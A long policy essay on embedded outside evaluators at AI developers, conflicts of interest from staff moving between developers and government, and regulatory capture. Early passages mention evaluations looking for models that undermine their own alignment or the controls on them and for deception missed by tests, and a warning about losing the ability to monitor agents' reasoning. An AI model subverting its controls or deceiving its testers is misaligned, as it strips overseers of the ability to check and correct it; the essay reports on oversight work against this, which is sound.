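Four outside organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for *subversion*, meaning attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception, under terms set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

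| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems open to them | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use, with the exceptions above | Agreed models, training records and monitoring data, for agreed questions and periods | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
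| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Employees OpenAI has authorised | No interviews listed in the terms |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR would set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence.

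Apollo has also accepted an unusual rule about what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it would also exclude a true account that left no trace in the records.

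Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, it could not tell the public until OpenAI released the model, if it ever did.

Transluce takes no money for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR also refuses payment and is funded by donations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that developers have given it model access and tokens (the units in which they measure model usage), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that relies on free access for its daily work has something to lose if developers withdraw it.

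Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI itself screens Transluce's staff for conflicts. Neither company is known to require a cooling-off period between working for a developer and evaluating it, in either order.

### Less than employee-like access

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve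 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answers that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important to the safety claims under review. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but points out that its announcement cited the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

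OpenAI may well have met the Accord, but it has not met Altman's pledge, which was not limited to a pilot. Starting with a pilot is sensible, especially when a careless visitor could leak a training method worth billions.

The narrow scope may already have caused trouble. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a report in the minor outlet EconoTimes, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

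A clean report on only one part of the training would give an official very little reassurance, however skilled the evaluator. Suppose development has ten parts, the official thinks there is a 50% chance that subversion occurred in one of them, and the evaluator always detects subversion in the parts it examines. If the evaluator examines one part and finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall only to 47%. If it examines eight and finds nothing, the estimate should fall to 17%.

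### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the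 three researchers warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and remains committed to outside evaluators.

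OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Many companies would dismiss an employee for sharing secrets without permission, and many would also be tempted to call a troublesome employee careless. Whichever is true here, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

OpenAI's list of approved contacts might help a little, because people on it know they are allowed to talk. But the company chooses who is on the list, and it is least likely to choose insiders who disagree with management, the kind of people Collins found so useful at LIGO.

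### Conditions for independence

Evaluators had set out what they wanted before most of these agreements existed. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than a hundred people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity, so some signatories stood to work under the conditions they were endorsing.

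The letter calls for evaluators that have editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be free to speak directly to the developer's board and to publish their findings, subject to a time-limited redaction process for a few purposes such as security and privacy. They should have secure funding and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, if their findings are unflattering. They should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

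METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this, though the letter makes no exception for model architecture. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. OpenAI's right to redact "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is far broader than the letter allows, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. The letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but it omits the employees who talk to them.

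The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. METR used it in May, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. AEF-1 weakens OpenAI's claim that no standard exists, although it was not written specifically for embedded evaluators.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) calls AEF-1 "Swiss cheese". He describes a hypothetical man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation organisation, and reviews the company while it is offering him a job. Bak-Coleman argues that no question on the checklist would expose these conflicts.

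His best objection is that AEF-1's question about employment covers only jobs with the developer or a direct competitor held during the evaluation, not past or prospective ones. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during a recent assessment of the company, yet the form correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures for this, although AEF-1 did not require METR to disclose the discussions.

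Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. He concedes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

Bak-Coleman goes too far when he treats such evaluations as clearly captured, because a job offer or a former employer gives an evaluator a reason to be biased but doesn't show that anyone acted on it. But most of the gaps he describes would be easy to close. The field is too small to exclude everyone who has worked for a developer, as a defender of AEF-1 could point out, but evaluators could still be required to disclose such work.

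One of his objections is harder to fix. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and no checklist can remove that incentive while the developer chooses the evaluator. Wijk and colleagues admitted to something like this in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Informing the public and reporting to a regulator

METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can tell the public. From about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. No official could have worked this out from Anthropic's public statements. (The work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.)

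Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

Neither reason has to stop METR from showing a regulator the full estimates in confidence. An evaluator's public reports have to leave out whatever a rival or an attacker could use, and readers have to trust the evaluator about what was omitted. A regulator can see everything and ask the evaluator to investigate further.

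At present, mostly only the developers have the full versions of evaluators' reports. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent but which has no public mandate. Officials can read what evaluators publish, and sometimes they hear from them directly, as when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September. The European Commission could probably demand an unredacted report from the developer under the AI Act, while AISI and CAISI could only ask for one.

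AISI and CAISI would have no power to stop anything, even after a damning report. The Commission could do more, because Article 93 of the Act lets it require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Elsewhere, a published report works mainly by embarrassing the company. That can be effective when the company is about to sell shares, but the effect depends on who reads the report. Investors might welcome the finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, even if it worried regulators.

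The developer can also let the arrangement end. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire within months, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, and the compulsory Illinois audits do not start until 2028. Dropping a respected evaluator would look bad, but replacing it with a friendlier one would look less bad because most people would not notice.

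Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A major difference is that bank examiners answer to the regulator. British financial law has a closer model for private evaluators. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can require a report on a firm from an outside expert, called a skilled person. The regulator can appoint the expert itself, and the firm pays.

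An AI authority with a similar power could hire METR or Apollo without letting the developer set the terms. It would still need a few people of its own to choose the evaluator, write the questions and notice a weak answer. It could also ask about particular uses, which OpenAI's current pilots largely leave out. The pilots cover training, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's tests, and none is designed to estimate how often a coding agent would bring down a hospital's booking system if it worked alone for a day.

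## Secondments, hiring from developers and the revolving door

Developers employ, or used to employ, many of the people who could help an authority decide how much autonomy to allow an AI agent. Officials who learn to make these decisions in government can expect job offers from developers later. Moving people in either direction can narrow the expertise gap faster than training, but it can also give officials personal reasons to please the company whose agent they are judging.

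### Four kinds of move

"Revolving door" usually refers to all movement of people between a public authority and the industry it oversees, but the benefits and risks depend on who moves and who still employs them.

| Move | Benefit to the authority | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A developer lends staff to government | Up-to-date knowledge of how agents behave | The secondee still works for the developer and expects to go back |
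| Government lends officials to a developer | Officials learn to read real logs | They see mainly what the developer shows them, and may get a job offer |
| Government hires former developer staff | Similar knowledge, with no second employer | They may still own shares, or have to criticise their own old work |
| Officials leave for a developer | The prospect of a good job later attracts able recruits | They may be lenient before they leave, or use their contacts afterwards |

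The AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied heavily on hiring. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. She stepped down from that role at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

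AISI nevertheless published results on GPT-6 Astra that were less reassuring than OpenAI's own summary. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that former employees always go easy on their old company, though one report can't rule out that they sometimes do.

In the United States, Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI in April, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* notes that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. In the milder account in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Both accounts could be true. A published rule, such as two years without handling Anthropic's affairs, would have let Burns and the department know which restrictions applied before he accepted.

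Lending officials to developers seems to be the rarest of these moves in AI, though officials might learn the most from it. An official who spent half of a six-month posting reading day-long logs, at two hours each, would read about 260, which is probably enough to learn what an ordinary run looks like.

Moves from government to developers are more common. In September 2026 OpenAI recruited Paul Christiano to the board of its non-profit foundation. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI before he joined the government, where he led safety work at the institute now called CAISSI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence policy, but someone with his background could also help the foundation oversee the company better.

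The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, has counted more than 100 senior officials from the Biden administration who went to AI companies, including 22 at OpenAI. Its list also covers Amazon and Meta, which hire for many reasons besides AI. The count shows that many officials make these moves, but not whether any of them did their public jobs badly.

Politicians also move from government to developers. Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister when Britain set up AISI, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments took into account that the British government had signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). Sunak had left office seven months before the signing, so he could not have negotiated the memorandum as Prime Minister.

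### Staff on loan who keep their shares

The largest current scheme for borrowing staff from technology companies is the US Tech Force, which the government's Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025. It recruits early-career engineers and puts them under managers from more than twenty companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The managers take unpaid leave for one or two years and become full-time government employees. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that they do not have to sell their shares.

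Two American laws were obstacles to the scheme. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, and Section 209 forbids anyone except the government to pay them for their government work. Technology companies pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares, or *vest*, in instalments while the employee stays at the company. Someone who had to give these up might lose far more than a year's government salary, and OPM called the problem an "existential challenge" for the scheme.

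The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (March 2026) concluded that the managers could generally keep their unvested shares. Section 209 prohibits pay that has an "intentional, direct link" to government service. The department's lawyers saw no such link, because the company awarded the shares for earlier work and would also let them vest during other kinds of leave. They advised companies to make any discretionary share awards before nominating someone for the scheme, and warned against giving people on government leave better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave.

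The lawyers did not decide whether the managers would have a conflict of interest under section 208. OPM had asked them to assume that each manager would stay out of any matter affecting their own company. They also assumed that the company was large and publicly traded with a varied business, and that the managers would work on separate technology projects without making policy. They left open how their reasoning applied to start-ups.

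These assumptions do not suit someone assessing frontier models, though they may suit someone modernising a tax system. OpenAI was not publicly traded in March 2026, and because it sells little besides AI, almost any rule on agents would affect its value. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, as saying that letting people advise on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" during that administration. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, would not rule out conflicts of interest.

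The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 avoids the worst of this because it does not cover ordinary companies. It lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, and some non-profits, normally for up to two years. CAISI could use it to borrow a professor but not an engineer from Anthropic.

British departments can take secondees from private companies without an open competition, normally for up to two years. The secondee usually stays on the company's payroll, and the department reimburses the company. It is mostly up to the department to judge whether a conflict of interest is manageable, and Parliament may disagree, as it did over Matt Clifford.

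### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, helped set up AISI and later advised the Prime Minister on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and he planned to keep the ARIA post.

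The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July, assessed the conflict of interest, and agreed safeguards with their department's most senior civil servant in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would make sure the company gained no advantage from what he learned there. Anthropic announced his job on 2 September.

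Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the dual role a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by *recusal* (standing aside from particular decisions). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, saying that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian described him as forced out by pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026).

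Neither Onwurah nor McDonald alleged that Clifford had misused his position, and Clifford had told the government about the job before it became public. The dispute was over whether recusal could be enough for the chair of a public body. In his reply to Onwurah, McDonald gave no example of a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve, but he asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

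Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, and the safeguards became much stricter. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it had used them. Because of its chair's other job, it also could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during those two months, however good the project was.

ARIA does not regulate AI, and its chair makes no autonomy decisions. A safety institute in the same position would have a harder time, because it could hardly stop working with Anthropic for two months.

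### Leniency or a show of skill

Economists have two hypotheses about officials who may later work for the industry they oversee. The *rent-seeking* hypothesis is that officials go easy on possible employers to get hired. The *human capital* hypothesis is that they are strict, because a tough and expert official is worth more to an employer. If the second is right, a ban on moving to industry could make officials less diligent.

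The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. According to the patent firm Boult, the study covered over 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms.

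That alone does not prove favouritism, because an examiner might admire a firm that files excellent applications, approve most of them, and later want to work there. But the patents in question had broader claims than others and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality. Examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2017), identified these likely employers by their location. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, which is hard to explain by the quality of the applications.

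Evidence for the other side comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times. The study measured how tough enforcement was by the share of losses recovered as damages, the likelihood of criminal proceedings, and how likely the SEC was to name the chief executive as a defendant. IR Magazine, describing an early draft, reports that all three were higher when the lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against the SEC. Overall, the study's results favoured the human capital hypothesis, though it also found some signs of rent seeking.

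The study could measure only cases that the SEC brought, so it would not show whether a lawyer had quietly persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight also argues, in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, that this kind of analysis may miss subtle effects. Cox and Thomas (2019) later reviewed the evidence on SEC staff in *Revolving Elites* and called it inconclusive.

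*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) traces the careers of American bank regulators through a large collection of published CVs, but does not measure how strictly they regulated future employers. More regulators left for the private sector during booms. Both arrivals and departures rose when regulators took more enforcement actions, which does not fit a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for people who understand the rules. Under that explanation, officials still have an incentive to keep the rules complicated, because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable.

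In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had apparently been paying for access to the senator. The drop suggests how much a former official's contacts can be worth, but it does not show whether clients got the decisions they wanted.

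### When there are only a few employers

Leniency toward possible future employers could affect nearly every decision made by an official who assesses frontier AI, because the official deals with perhaps five large developers and any of them might offer a job. A patent examiner, by contrast, handles applications from many firms, most of which will never make the examiner an offer. If 3% of applications came from likely employers, leniency would distort at most 3% of the examiner's decisions.

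The finding that favouritism follows the hiring cycle is also worrying, because developers are growing quickly and officials have good reason to think about future jobs with them. If the pattern that Lucca and colleagues found in banking also holds in AI, AISI and CAISI would be most likely to lose staff during an AI boom, when they need them most.

The SEC result may not apply as well to AI. The SEC lawyers left to join law firms, not the companies they had accused of fraud. Tough enforcement brings law firms more defence work, so it doesn't hurt the lawyers' future employers. But if an official refuses to let a coding agent run for a day, the developer loses sales, and that developer might be the official's next employer.

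The effect of a possible job at a developer also depends on the official's task. Someone at AISI who finds a serious flaw in a developer's classifier has shown a skill that the developer would pay for, while refusing permission impresses the developer much less. The prospect of such a job may therefore make officials better at testing but less willing to refuse permission. AISI currently does mostly testing, which limits the danger, but a future authority with the power to refuse permission would need stricter rules on staff than AISI does.

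Contacts are probably at least as valuable in AI as in Congress, because the field is so small. If only a dozen officials understand long agent runs, a developer that hires one may gain an easy introduction to the other eleven.

It will be hard to test any of this on AI officials. About 112 of the lawyers in the SEC study left for law firms. If an institute of AISI's size lost fifteen technical staff a year, it would take more than seven years to match that number, and the work would have changed greatly by then. Authorities will therefore have to base their rules on evidence from other fields.

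### Judging one's own employer

Suppose an engineer takes a year's unpaid leave from the coding agent's developer to work for a US public authority that can approve or refuse extra autonomy. The developer had awarded her $240,000 in shares, which vest in twelve quarterly instalments of $20,000. She has received and sold four instalments, so $160,000 has yet to vest, half of it during her year at the authority. The developer then asks the authority to let the agent work alone for a day with a hospital's deployment credentials, and her manager at the authority assigns her the request.

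If approval would raise the share price by 5%, her $160,000 of unvested shares would gain $8,000. Her career at the developer gives her a stronger incentive to recommend approval. Suppose recommending refusal would cut her chance of promotion by twenty percentage points, and the promotion is worth $100,000 a year for three years. Her expected loss would be $60,000, more than seven times the gain on her shares. Making her give up the shares would cost her $160,000 and leave the larger incentive in place.

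The balance is different if the developer is a start-up that sells little besides the agent. Approval might then raise the value of its shares by half, and she would gain $80,000.

She must hand back the file on this request because she still works for the developer, and under Section 208 the developer's financial interest counts as hers. The prohibition covers advice as well as decisions, so she could not help a colleague with the file unless she obtained a waiver.

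Her advice would still be worth having, especially if it was unfavourable. Suppose she would support her employer's request 95% of the time if the agent was safe and 50% of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, an official who began 50% confident that the agent was safe should rise only to 66% if she supported the request, but fall to 9% if she opposed it. Her opposition is stronger evidence because people seldom speak against their own employer without a reason. An authority that obtained a waiver could therefore record her doubts and give less weight to her support, without giving her a vote.

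Even then, her duty of confidentiality to the developer may stop her from describing a run she remembers in which the classifier failed badly. The authority would have to demand the log of that run from the developer, and it can only do that if it knows which log to ask for.

Recusal also extends beyond her own employer's requests. If five developers each make the same number of requests, recusing herself from her employer's removes a fifth of her work. But refusing a rival's request to run its agent for a day would help her employer's sales. If she must avoid every matter that affects her employer, as OPM told the Justice Department to assume, she may have no requests left to assess. If she does assess rivals' requests, those companies will worry about showing their logs to someone who returns to a competitor in January.

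She could still spend her year teaching officials how to read an open model's logs and where agents tend to go wrong, because using an open model raises no question of permission. The officials would keep what they had learned after she went back, and nobody would have to wonder whether she had favoured her employer.

### What the safeguards cost

Teaching won't be enough for an authority that needs permanent staff. It can use several other safeguards, but each costs money or makes recruitment harder.

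A *cooling-off period* limits what officials may do for a time after they leave public office. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not represent his new law firm's clients before the agency for a year, but POGO pointed out that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A similar rule would have little effect in AI, because a former official could help write a developer's safety case without meeting the authority.

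A complete ban on working for developers would be more effective, but talented people might refuse to join the authority if they faced a long period without pay afterwards. The authority could pay them to wait. Six months on AISI's top salary comes to £72,500, so fifteen leavers a year would cost about £1.1 million, less than 2% of the institute's funding. Six months is probably long enough for much of what they know about particular models to go out of date. The study of lobbyists suggests that their contacts will last longer, so a ban on lobbying former colleagues should run for two years or more.

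An obvious requirement for people who join the authority permanently is that they give up their shares in developers. They can usually sell shares in a listed company, but shares in a private one may be hard to sell, and they normally lose unvested shares when they leave. Compensating ten recruits for $160,000 of lost shares each would take 16% of CAISSI's annual budget. That may be worthwhile for recruits from companies whose value depends mainly on AI. It is harder to justify for recruits from large, diversified companies, whose shares give them only a small incentive to help their former employer.

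Secondments could also run only from the authority to developers. The official would remain on public pay and could promise not to work for the host company for two years. If five of AISI's hundred technical staff each spent six months away, the institute would lose 2.5% of its technical working time that year. Officials who never assessed the host again after returning could not use much of what they learned there, so it would be more sensible to let them assess it with a colleague who has no connection to the company.

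Higher government pay makes a developer's offer less tempting, though no government will match the largest offers. A retention bonus would at least make officials lose money by leaving early, as share schemes do for developers' staff. Paying £60,000 to each member of AISI's technical staff who completed three years would cost at most £2 million a year.

Few academics own shares in developers, so hiring from universities may avoid some conflicts of interest. But academics have usually seen fewer long agent runs than developers' engineers have, and some rely on developers for grants or free access to models. Younger academics may also hope to work for a developer later. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that later hired them, so officials who have never worked in the industry may still want to please firms in it.

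The easiest safeguard may be to divide the work. Recruits from developers could look for flaws in the agents of any company in which they have no remaining financial interest, because finding flaws mostly serves both their ambition and the public interest. A few long-serving officials with no shares in developers and no job waiting at one could decide whether to grant permission. These officials would still learn much of what they know about agents from colleagues who came from developers, and could pick up the industry's outlook in the process.

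## Regulatory capture through dependence on knowledge

An official can adopt an industry's outlook without owning shares in it or hoping for a job there, so rules on shares and job offers do little to prevent this. If an authority relies on a developer's data, tests and vocabulary, even honest officials may end up making much the same decisions as the developer would have, and sometimes those decisions will be right.

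### What counts as capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated industry steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of it in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. His examples included occupational licences, which can protect people already in a trade from newcomers.

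Stigler also thought that researchers should infer the real purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find, since nearly every rule leaves somebody better off. They think anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. what the public interest is, stated definitely enough for critics to dispute it;
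2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised American railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would see things more as the railways did as it got older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, which does not show what the commission did.

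Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it *strong* if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and *weak* if the regulation still does more good than harm. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, whereas in *corrosive capture* the industry weakens the rules or their enforcement. With an autonomy ceiling, a developer might attempt the first by pressing for tests so expensive that only the largest companies can afford them, or the second by pressing for a ceiling that is too high.

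### Influence without a bribe

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explain how information gives an industry influence. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to learn about a firm. The agency sometimes discovers a fact that would cost the firm money and sometimes discovers nothing. The legislature can't tell which has happened, so the agency can do the firm a favour by keeping quiet, and that favour is worth more when the legislature knows less.

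Carpenter and Moss group this model of capture with theories of implicit bribery because the firm has to offer something in return. In AI, however, the reward could be something respectable, such as early access to the next AI model. AISI relies on developers' goodwill for that access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if nobody ever mentions it. There is no public evidence that this has softened AISI's findings.

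Laffont and Tirole propose reducing what the firm can gain from the agency's silence. Suppose an official's report determines whether a coding agent may run for six hours or twenty-four, and the longer run would bring the developer $10 million in sales. Hiding a bad result is then worth up to $10 million to the developer. If the law limits the first increase to eight hours, hiding the result may be worth only $1 million. The drawback is that the public must wait longer for a safe agent to do more work.

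*Cultural capture* needs no reward. In his chapter on it in Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak argues that officials are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to, or know. The officials may not realise this is happening.

A unit of measurement can have the same effect. Suppose the developer reports that 99.99% of its agent's actions are harmless, and the official adopts that percentage as the measure of safety. If the agent takes 5,000 actions a day, it takes a harmful one every two days on average. The developer's figure is true, but an official who had started from the hospital's needs would have asked how many harmful actions the agent takes per day.

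Carpenter and Moss apply their usual test to cultural capture. A change in how officials think counts only if firms deliberately caused it for their own benefit and it harmed the public. By that standard, an authority that adopts a misleading percentage because it has no other figures is not captured; *dependence* is a better term. The hospital suffers the same outages either way, but the remedies differ. An authority can reduce dependence by building its own tests, while capture may call for investigating the developer or removing an official.

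### When the developer's test becomes the official standard

The distinction is hardest to draw when an authority adopts a developer's autonomy test. Suppose the developer tests its coding agent in 200 simulated eight-hour shifts, and the agent passes if it causes a serious outage in at most one. The authority, which has no test of its own, makes this test the official requirement for an agent to work alone in a hospital for a day.

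There are innocent reasons to base an official test on the developer's own simulation. The developer knows how its agents fail, and officials might need a year to build a simulation as good. The developer will also benefit because it already passes, but that is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case, in which large firms that had complied with American limits on cotton dust stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but inertia or public support would also explain why the rule lasted.

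To apply the three-part test, the authority must first state what outcome it wants for the public. If it wants less than one serious outage per thousand days, anyone can check whether the developer's test is strict enough. An agent that fails in one shift per hundred has about a 40% chance of passing, so the test is far too easy. It also leaves open what happens between the eighth hour and the twenty-fourth.

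A weak test does not by itself show that policy shifted, because the authority might have chosen a worse one on its own. Its earlier drafts would help show whether policy did shift. If officials had planned to require 3,000 full days and settled for 200 short shifts after meeting the developer, the policy moved in the developer's favour. The officials might still have had a good reason, such as cost.

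The third part requires evidence of what the developer did. An internal message showing that its engineers knew most failures came after the tenth hour, and that the developer proposed eight-hour shifts for that reason, would be strong evidence of capture. A threat to withhold future models if the authority chose a longer test would be too. If the engineers had never run the agent for longer than eight hours, the authority adopted the developer's honest mistake.

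Most of the evidence needed to prove capture would be in the developer's files. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently more common. Their standard is a good one for accusations of capture but would be a poor one for deciding whether to take precautions, since an authority with a large information gap might never be able to meet it.

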